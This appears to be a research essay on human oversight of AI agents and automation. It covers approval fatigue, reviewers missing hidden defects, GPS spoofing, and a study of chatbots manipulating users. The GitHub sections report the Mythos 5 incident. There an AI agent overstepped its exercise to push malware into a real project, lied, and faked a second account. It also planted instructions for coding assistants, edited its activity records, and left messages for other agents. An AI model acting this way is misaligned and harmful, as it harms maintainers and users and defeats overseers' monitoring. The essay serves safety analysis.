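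Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, but even that may be too strong, because the smaller group had only six people. If the effect of a failure wore off, people should return to their normal level. Participants fixed 14 of 36 hidden defects (39 per cent) that came before the visible failure in their round, and one in eleven is far below that. Chance or harder tasks may have contributed, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The two groups' fixed defects also add up to 13, while the paper's overall rate for defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, a standard exact test would no longer find a significant difference (*p* would be about 0.14).

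The gap between confidence and success is on firmer ground, because it appears in all six tasks.

| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
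| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The success rate varied ninefold across the six defects, but confidence hardly changed. Participants spent longer on average on merging classes than on totalling charges (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so more time alone did not ensure success. Because success rates differed so much, the overall figure of 39 per cent applies to these six defects, not to programmers' reviews in general, and a different set could easily have given 20 or 60 per cent.

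Skill appeared to help. The 6 programmers who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent of hidden defects, the 23 who rated themselves intermediate fixed 39 per cent, and the 7 who rated themselves advanced fixed 57 per cent, though the last figure comes from only 14 tasks. Experience of delegating to AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people checked the agents' work.

Participants also improved between rounds, from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. More of them tested a particular requirement and recognised what they found, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, as may the results they had just seen, which led one participant to suspect "a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, programmers are not shown such results after three tasks, and a hidden defect may not surface for months.

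The laboratory setting may have made people either more or less careful than they would be in practice. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an agent that is nearly always right. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

### Approval fatigue

Programmers also review an agent's actions while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

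Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97 per cent according to its August figures. These rates don't show how carefully users checked the commands, because if 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent. To distinguish care from habit, someone would have to insert a command that users should refuse.

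Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

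Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and people may take more care with their own files than with a vendor's test environment. Anthropic also does not say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the prompt came later for people who clicked faster, some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

Tiredness cannot explain the first figure, though, because people who had seen only a few prompts still let through five out of six dangerous commands. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. Another likely cause is that the prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts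 a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so the user can perceive the command correctly and still be unable to project what it will do.

### Twenty actions or five hundred

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions for review, the usual remedy for a missed danger, can backfire because each extra request leaves the reviewer less attention for the dangerous one.

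Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions in a day, one of them harmful, and a filter ranks them by risk. The filter can send the top 20 or the top 500 to a human reviewer. The harmful action has an 80 per cent chance of being in the top 20 and a 99 per cent chance of being in the top 500. If it is among the actions sent, the reviewer recognises it 90 per cent of the time when checking 20 actions and 30 per cent of the time when checking 500. The probability of catching it is the probability that the reviewer sees it multiplied by the probability that they then recognise it.

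| Actions sent for review | Harmful action included | Recognised if included | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 500 | 99% | 30% | 30% |

All these rates are assumptions, and different ones could favour the longer list. Its reviewer would catch more harmful actions than the shorter list's reviewer if they still recognised more than 73 per cent of them (0.72/0.99), or if the filter put the harmful action in the top 20 less than a third of the time. Twenty actions picked at random would include the harmful one only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the shorter list is useful only with a good filter.

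Anthropic measured recognition rates of 17 per cent for the short list and 5 per cent for the long one, much lower than the assumed rates. At the measured rates, the reviewer would catch the harmful action about 14 per cent of the time with 20 requests and 5 per cent with 500. The reviewer with the short list still does better, but neither reviewer gives much protection.

Turan reached a similar result by simulation, using 125 risky-looking or ambiguous actions. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, then gets steadily worse. With a limit of 25 requests, sending every action for review let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64 per cent of the actions let 42 per cent through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and that he had no human data to fit it to. His assumption that a fresh reviewer makes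 no mistakes also looks optimistic beside the 17 per cent in Anthropic's test.

One reviewer may soon have to watch several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way such systems can fail.

### How experienced users supervise

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code in practice, and The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces its text. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Yet according to The Decoder, users with around 750 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for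 new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they switch from approving each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and would be a sensible use of limited attention.

But the same figures could have less flattering explanations. Automatic approval may have risen partly because users discovered how to change the default setting. Users who have switched off the prompts can control the agent only by interrupting it, so they should interrupt more often even if they are no more vigilant. People who dislike the tool stop using it, so the experienced group leaves them out. The interruption rate also does not show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments. They let 91 per cent of turns run to the end, and a hidden defect like the missing refund gives them no reason to interrupt.

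### Whether people can choose what to check

Almost nobody defends exhaustive review of an agent's work. A programmer who reads and tests every line as closely as if she had written it saves little by delegating, and Dissanayake and colleagues say this would defeat the purpose. They want calibrated review, in which programmers check more closely where the available evidence is weak.

Some programmers already divide the work this way. In a profile published by IBM, the company's architect Gabe Goodhart describes letting agents write a whole new project unattended, then refining the code piece by piece. He always makes the commit himself, which formally accepts the code into the project's history. He reviews a meaningful piece of work at each of a few points he has chosen. Anthropic's data give this approach some support, since users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed but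 only 3 per cent of its permission requests, though people may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with. Developers tend to treat a plan they approve as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). But the agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may become outdated, as plans did in the office teams.

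The objection to selective review is that people cannot tell which outputs need it. The hidden-defect experiment supports this, because someone who reviewed only the code they felt unsure about would have skipped most of the faulty code. A radiologist who follows a false suggestion has the same difficulty.

Writing permission rules in advance does not obviously solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for which kinds of action an agent could take freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. Compared with people working without such rules, they saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but also blocked fewer of those actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, the rules allowed 15 and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

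That result fits poorly with the assumption in the 20-or-500 example that people read more carefully when they have less to read. These participants had fewer prompts and approved a larger share of them. The comparison is imperfect because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had earlier chosen to be asked about. Still, having fewer requests evidently does not guarantee that people will pay more attention to each one.

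A machine could choose which actions need a person's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes this screening by risk as the only design supposed to offer both low fatigue and high security. The survey found no product using it, although Anthropic's auto mode, announced two months earlier, works in much the same way. In auto mode, a second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August.

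In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught 6 of the 116 that it let through, or 5 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point better than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for testers to catch too, though six catches are too few to be sure.

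However, "clearly dangerous" commands are the easy cases. On Turan's harder set, his filter could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly everything to the human. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions also isn't designed to stop an agent from writing a billing function that ignores refunds.

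A filter could instead learn from what users have approved before. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating those approvals as preferences, because users give many of them when they are tired or facing a deadline. A filter trained on them would learn to approve whatever tired or rushed users approve. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to slow users down at important moments and employers to rotate reviewers before their attention fails.

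Dissanayake and colleagues suggest more specific help, in which the tool states what a passing check covers and which requirements remain untested. In the billing task, the tool could display "No test included a refund" under the pass result. The programmer could then try a refund without first having to sense that something was wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether programmers would do this, or whether they would start to click past these lines too after seeing many of them.

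## Deliberate manipulation of inputs and advice

When a coding agent leaves refunds out of a bill, it has usually misread the brief. But someone could also have introduced the same error deliberately, and that person would have considered which tests the reviewer was likely to run.

Someone can mislead a human-AI decision team at several points. In the case of the ambulance dispatcher and her routing program, an intruder could alter the road database so that an open bridge appears closed, and both would then start from false data. Whoever controls the program could set it to favour a particular hospital, so that it steers her there despite having the right data. An outsider could also post a false notice on a web page that the program summarises. The dispatcher would then read the outsider's claim in the program's words, with nothing to show where it came from.

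She needs a different check for each kind of manipulation. A second source of information about the bridge would expose the altered database. To find out that the program favours one hospital, she needs advice from someone with no stake in the choice. To catch the planted notice, she has to see the page that was summarised.

The National Academies committee distinguishes obvious attacks, such as shutting down a trusted sensor, from subtle ones that corrupt the data entering a system. When a sensor shuts down, people at least know that they lack information. The committee lists methods for detecting and overcoming such attacks among the gaps in research on situation awareness.

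### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to the Saudi port of Jeddah. Ships usually get their position from satellite navigation systems such as GPS, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the sea. A transmitter can drown out these signals (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

The public evidence comes mostly from the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's position to other vessels. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the Antonia's broadcast position jumped sharply before the accident and at one point was some 80 km inland. The maritime data company Windward called spoofing the likely cause (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). A captain at the tracking company Pole Star Global later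 concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*).

These companies sell tracking and risk data, and their conclusions are not those of an official inquiry with access to the bridge. The shipping line, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing when Inside GNSS covered the case in *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

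The broadcasts are good evidence of interference, but they explain the grounding less well because what the ship transmitted may differ from what the crew saw. Anybody who saw the ship 80 km inland on a chart would know that the position was wrong. If false signals led the crew onto the shoal, they probably also produced a smaller, believable error at a critical moment. Or the crew may have known that the satellite position was useless and made a mistake when estimating the ship's position by other means. Bridge recordings and interviews could show which happened, but the published accounts contain neither.

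### Why three displays can amount to one witness

Inside GNSS notes that a crew relying on an electronic chart may misjudge its position without seeing any sign of an error. The chart is drawn correctly, and only the ship's symbol is in the wrong place.

Suppose a false signal moves a ship's calculated position 0.6 nautical miles to the west. The displays show the ship in the middle of a channel, but it is really close to a shoal on the eastern side. A lighthouse stands due east. (The figures are illustrative.)

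| Instrument | Source of the reading | What the crew sees | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart | Satellite receiver | Ship in mid-channel | No |
| Second chart display | Same receiver | Ship in mid-channel | No |
| AIS | Same receiver | Ship in mid-channel | No |
| Radar distance to the lighthouse | Radar echo | 2.4 miles, where the chart position implies 3.0 | Yes |
| Depth sounder | Echo from the seabed | 25 metres, where the chart gives 60 | Yes |

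The first three rows all come from one receiver, so an officer who compares them gets the same answer three times. The radar and the depth sounder provide independent checks, because a false satellite signal does not change the distance to the lighthouse or the depth of the water. But somebody has to compare their readings with the chart. If the software automatically lays the radar picture over the satellite position, a mismatch between the radar coastline and the charted one may be visible, but only to someone looking for it.

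A second satellite receiver would help with breakdowns. If each receiver fails in one hour out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. This calculation doesn't apply to spoofing, because a false transmission can reach both receivers at once.

Software can reject some false positions by checking whether the ship could have moved that fast, since no container ship covers 80 km in a minute. This catches the large jumps that tracking companies count. Schuler cites Windward for an average jump of 6,300 km in early 2025, up from 600 km in the previous quarter, while Inside GNSS gives 6,300 km as the upper end of the range. Errors this large are easy to see. A small, gradual error is more dangerous to a ship near a shoal, but it could pass the speed test and would barely show up in such statistics.

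### An adviser with a hidden objective

A navigator with false satellite data can check it against their surroundings, but a person who asks a chatbot which product to buy often relies on the same chatbot to explain the alternatives. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025) tested what happens when the chatbot has a hidden aim.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three AI advisers, making six groups of about 39. Each person worked through three hypothetical situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price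 but expensive subscription fees. In the emotional situations, the best option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. All three advisers were versions of GPT-4o, then a leading language model, with different instructions. The neutral adviser was told to help the user. The manipulative adviser was given a hidden target among the harmful options. Its scoring rule gave 100 points for the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third adviser had the same target and scoring rule, plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three also received the participant's personality scores.

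| Share of decisions | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, shifted towards harm | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, shifted towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, shifted towards harm | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, shifted towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent for the manipulative and neutral advisers in financial decisions. The effect sizes in the paper match the figures in the table.)

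The hidden objective added about 33 harmful shifts per 100 financial decisions and 30 per 100 emotional ones. A switch from one harmful option to another counted as a harmful shift, so not all of these people abandoned the best option. More than a quarter of the financial decisions also got worse after a conversation with the neutral adviser, which was trying to help, so an outcome alone is not enough to tell whether the adviser had a hidden aim.

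Adding the tactics made no detectable difference to how often people shifted towards harm, but it may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial group, 13 per cent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive after talking to the plain manipulative adviser, compared with 29 per cent after talking to the one with tactics. Participants were not asked about motives directly, so others may have suspected one without saying so. Still, 87 per cent found the plain manipulative adviser helpful, which suggests that a user's satisfaction is a poor test of whose interests the advice serves.

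### Steering people with true statements

Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which uses open argument, from manipulation, which serves a hidden aim. Both differ from deception, which means causing someone to believe something false. A salesman can persuade or manipulate a customer without lying to her.

Consider a fitness tracker that costs $60 plus $8 a month, and another that costs $120 with no fees. Over the first year the subscription tracker costs $156. An adviser can truthfully tell the buyer that it costs half as much today, then change the subject whenever she asks about later costs. She could check every sentence and still end up with the worse deal. (The prices are illustrative.)

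In the experiment, the adviser with the list of tactics used diversion in 23.1 per cent of its messages about purchases and fabricated information in 3.9 per cent. If the fabrications were spread randomly, about two-thirds of ten-message conversations would contain none (0.961¹⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a fact-checker would find nothing false in them. The buyer would do better to ask what the adviser has left out, but she may need a second adviser to find out.

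An experiment on persuasion may find that an AI system changes many people's minds, but unless the researchers check whether its claims were true and its aim was disclosed, the result could reflect good arguments as easily as deceit.

Sabour's experiment has limits. Participants risked no money, and the products had no names, so nobody could look up a review or discover that a seller did not exist. A real buyer might do so, or might trust the chatbot and not search. Each of the 233 participants made three decisions, so the 699 decisions are not fully independent, though the differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the main finding. The researchers also instructed the model to manipulate, so the results show how people respond to a manipulative adviser but don't estimate how often commercial assistants manipulate users. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the effects could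 be larger or smaller with its successors.

### Fake reviewers on GitHub

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real person who had to decide whether to accept its work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that had attacked real systems in other tests, took 17 of these actions.

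In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source network scanner on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project was unrelated to the exercise. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it.

NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the exchange on the project's page. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied from the account that had submitted the code, claiming the code was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the change.

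Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code, and it confirmed his suspicion, so he stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

In its August report, AISI credited a human maintainer with catching the code. Reuters also reported that a passer-by raised the alarm, which the project could not have counted on. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One rejected attempt also does not show how often such attempts would fail against a busier or more trusting maintainer.

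### What the maintainer could check

The maintainer could not easily find out whether Lena Brandt existed, but did not need to know this to make the decision. They could read the proposed change, ask whether the program needed it and see what it did when it ran. According to AISI, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built to contain malware. A harmless-looking update that tries to install something hidden is unsafe, however many friendly comments it receives.

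Comments carry some information when they come from separate people. Suppose the maintainer initially thinks the change is as likely to be malicious as not, and an independent reviewer judges such changes correctly 80 per cent of the time. Demir's warning multiplies the odds that the code is malicious by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The submitter's denial does not change these odds, because honest and dishonest submitters both defend their code. The maintainer's conclusion then depends on how much weight to give the second account.

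| What the maintainer assumes about the supporters | Odds that the code is malicious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No supporter except the submitter | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One supporter, a separate reviewer | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two supporters, both separate reviewers | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Any number of supporters, all controlled by the submitter | 4 to 1 | 80% |

An agent that can easily create accounts can keep adding supporters until a maintainer who relies on the number of supporters agrees. The maintainer counts the same evidence more than once, as did the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of the same shadow as separate confirmation, but here someone faked the agreement to cause that mistake.

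The agent also tried to influence people through their own AI tools. It planted instructions where it reasoned that automated coding assistants might read and follow them, and it sent people files for them or their assistants to run. If an assistant had followed planted instructions and told its user that a file was safe, the user would have received the attacker's claim from a source she already trusted. She could still have checked the claim by running the file in isolation, but she would have had less reason to do so than if a stranger had made it.

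### Whether the agent knew that its targets were real

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in most of its runs, but took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found that in some runs agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed.

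Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

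When Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The other models' lower rates are encouraging, but they come from only one decision in one run.

The code was equally dangerous whatever the agent believed, so the maintainer did not need to settle that question. The agent's beliefs matter more to someone who monitors it by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's excuse in another incident.

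### Why average accuracy says little about safety

Accidental errors occur in safe and dangerous situations alike. A satellite receiver may break down in the open sea as easily as beside a shoal, and an AI system misreads some easy cases along with the hard ones. Someone deliberately manipulating the receiver can wait until the ship is near a shoal, where an error is more dangerous.

Suppose a project's reviewers catch 99 per cent of malicious changes to ordinary code but only 40 per cent of those hidden in a rarely used type of file. If 1 per cent of past malicious changes were in such files, the reviewers' average is

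0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.984

or 98.4 per cent. That is a fair forecast for next year if attackers go on choosing files as they did before. An attacker who knows about the weak spot will put every change there.

| Attempts | Chance that one gets through, at the average rate | Chance that one gets through, at the weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 99% |

The second row assumes that the reviewers learn nothing from earlier attempts. Real reviewers would become suspicious, unless each attempt seemed to come from a different person. AISI's agent considered continuing under a new identity after someone publicly challenged its code.

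Safety therefore depends on the detection rate in the worst case an attacker can find and reach, which past accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't reveal. A project could estimate this rate by paying people to try to get harmless test changes past the reviewers. Because the result would depend on the testers' skill, a low success rate would prove less than a high one.

An attacker can choose which people to target as well as which cases. In the financial decisions in Sabour's study, participants with lower self-esteem shifted towards harmful choices more often. Those with greater trust in AI seemed to do so too, but that result could easily be chance (*P* = 0.09). A company that knew its users' traits could target those most likely to give way, even if the average user would resist.

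Manipulation also interferes with review. Someone who makes an honest error will usually help correct it, but AISI's agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The drone crews with a hijacked pilot had a similar problem because they depended on the pilot's messages.

### Records of where information came from

A record of origin shows which sensor, person or program supplied a piece of information, and who has changed it since. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They also report that the evidence for these principles varies considerably in maturity, and that work on groups of agents and their supply chains is still at the research stage. Their support for such records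 is expert agreement, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that the records stop manipulation.

Records did help after the fact at AISI. Its security staff noticed traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They traced it to the GitHub attack and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began, because the monitoring was general and not designed to watch the exercise live. Reuters later checked Demir's account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, which were useful because the agent could not edit them.

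A record of where information came from cannot establish that the information is true. A ship's receiver could attach a valid digital signature to a false position, and checking the signature would show only that this receiver had calculated it. Similarly, GitHub's records correctly showed that an account named Lena Brandt had posted a comment. The ship's officer can still learn from the record that three displays share one receiver and therefore count as one source.

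For advice, the corresponding record would show who instructed the adviser and what they rewarded. Sabour and colleagues point out that advertisers must disclose sponsorship and that consumers discount advertisers' claims. They call for transparency rules for AI, but no group in their experiment knew about the hidden objective, so the experiment cannot show how much disclosure would help.

### Second sources and separate checkers

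The evidence for using a second source is better, though it comes mostly from single cases. A second source helps only if an attack that corrupts the first does not also corrupt the second. Radar meets this condition when satellite signals are falsified, and running the code met it when reviewers were fake. At Minab, nobody had forged anything, but repeated review of one record still failed because there was no separate evidence to check it against. That review would have been even less effective against a forged record.

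A drawback of second sources is that somebody has to decide which source to believe when they disagree. A crew that has often seen its satellite position jump might dismiss a correct reading. The National Academies committee therefore wants research on attacks that target people's confidence in information as well as its accuracy.

Separating the adviser from the checker addresses steering, which a second data source may miss. In Sabour's experiment, the same chatbot recommended an option and answered every question about it. The experiment didn't test whether separation helps, because no participant had a second adviser with no option to promote and no access to the conversation.

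Demir's consultation with Claude is the closest thing to such a test, since Claude had no stake in getting the code accepted. But Claude and Mythos 5 come from the same company, and related models may overlook the same things. Claude's confirmation was useful mainly because the code could also be run in isolation. Demir would have been wise to run it that way even if Claude had called it safe.

Separate copies of a model may still communicate with each other. AISI found that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. A team that relies on one agent to check another therefore also has to control what each can read, including anything the other has left in public.

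## Which stages to automate, monitor and redesign

Second sources and separate checkers take time and staff, so a team can't use them for every piece of information. The team has to choose which parts of the work to give to a machine and which parts of the machine's work to watch most closely. Researchers began studying that choice long before language models existed, in experiments that varied how much of a task a machine did and then made the machine fail.

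### Four stages and how much of each to automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. *A Foundation of Automation for Future Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an article from the American defence information centre HDIAC, maps these stages onto Boyd's loop, and they fit the first four stages of the decision cycle just as well. The machine can do more or less of the work within each stage, as the ambulance dispatcher's program could.

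| Decision cycle | Stage in the 2000 framework | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Acquiring information | Lists every incoming report | Hides reports it rates as irrelevant |
| Interpret | Analysing information | Puts the reports on a map | Predicts when the ambulance will arrive |
| Decide | Selecting a decision | Offers three hospitals | Picks a hospital unless the dispatcher objects |
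| Act | Carrying it out | Drafts the message to the crew | Sends the ambulance |
| Review | None | | |

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic firing modes, for example, differed in level.

The framework has no review stage, so experiments that use it show little about how teams find and correct mistakes afterwards. The National Academies committee also reports complaints that such schemes treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of labour in advance. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber reply that the level of automation can change during the work, and that a designer still has to decide who does what.

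### Eighteen experiments with failing machines

The committee's advice draws on a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means a later stage, a higher level or both. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is

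τ = (*R* − *F*) / *P*

where *P* is the number of pairs of conditions, *R* the number in which the score rose with more automation and *F* the number in which it fell. If performance improves at every step, τ is +1. If it gets worse at every step, τ is −1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
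| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while the automation was working but made it worse when the automation stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The loss of awareness was less consistent than the loss of performance. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

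These figures measure how consistently a result went in one direction, not how large it was. In an experiment with two conditions, τ is −1 whether the people with more automation did slightly worse after the breakdown or lost control completely, provided the difference was statistically significant. The team scored conditions without a significant difference as tied, which could hide real effects in small experiments.

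The losses seemed to grow when the machine selected an action as well as supplying or analysing information. Six of the experiments compared machines that did and did not select an action, and in these the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the situation, so they know more about it when the machine stops.

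The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The team also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis about where to be careful, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Endsley had reached similar conclusions from her own experiments. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE paper on automation in aviation, reproduces a chart from a 1995 study in which she and Kiris compared five arrangements, from manual work through decision support to full automation. People were better able to take over from intermediate arrangements than from full automation. She later described an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system is and the more it does, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to when it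 fails.

The committee concludes that AI will be most useful, and carry the least out-of-the-loop risk, when it helps people understand events, particularly by combining large amounts of varied data. AI that recommends decisions may help if people can easily see the basis for its recommendations. A system that performs a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it, carries the most risk. Intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem.

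### Experts and newer machines

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and concluded that the trade-offs were absent. Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly, in a reply to Kaber, that complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to deduce performance from a level of automation. Defenders of the effect respond that the nuclear simulation and its measures were too limited to support such a strong conclusion.

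Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also moved away from simple laboratory tasks, and its results favoured automation. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. An intermediate level still gave much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost. The student experiments are therefore a good reason for a workplace with trained staff to test what happens when the machine stops, but they are a poor basis for predicting the result.

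Automated systems have also changed since researchers first identified automation bias. Macnamara (2026) points out that those early systems were rudimentary, with fixed rules that always produced the same output from the same input. People may be especially inclined to favour information from an AI system over information from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. If so, the older experiments understate the problem. Current systems also fail differently. A language model that misinterprets its task usually keeps producing fluent text, whereas an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects.

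Tests with current AI agents have mostly kept the division of labour fixed and measured how well people check the result. An exception is Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which the automatic classifier blocked far more of them than the human testers did. Human approval gives little protection if the person approves nearly everything. But the testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, so they would have been a poor backup if it had failed.

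### When the error arrives with the information

The meta-analysis measured how well people took over from a machine that had stopped, but no machine stopped at Minab. Maven combined data from many sources, the kind of support the committee considers safest, and passed on a false description of a building. It also recommended targets, but a version that only displayed them on a map would have passed on the same description.

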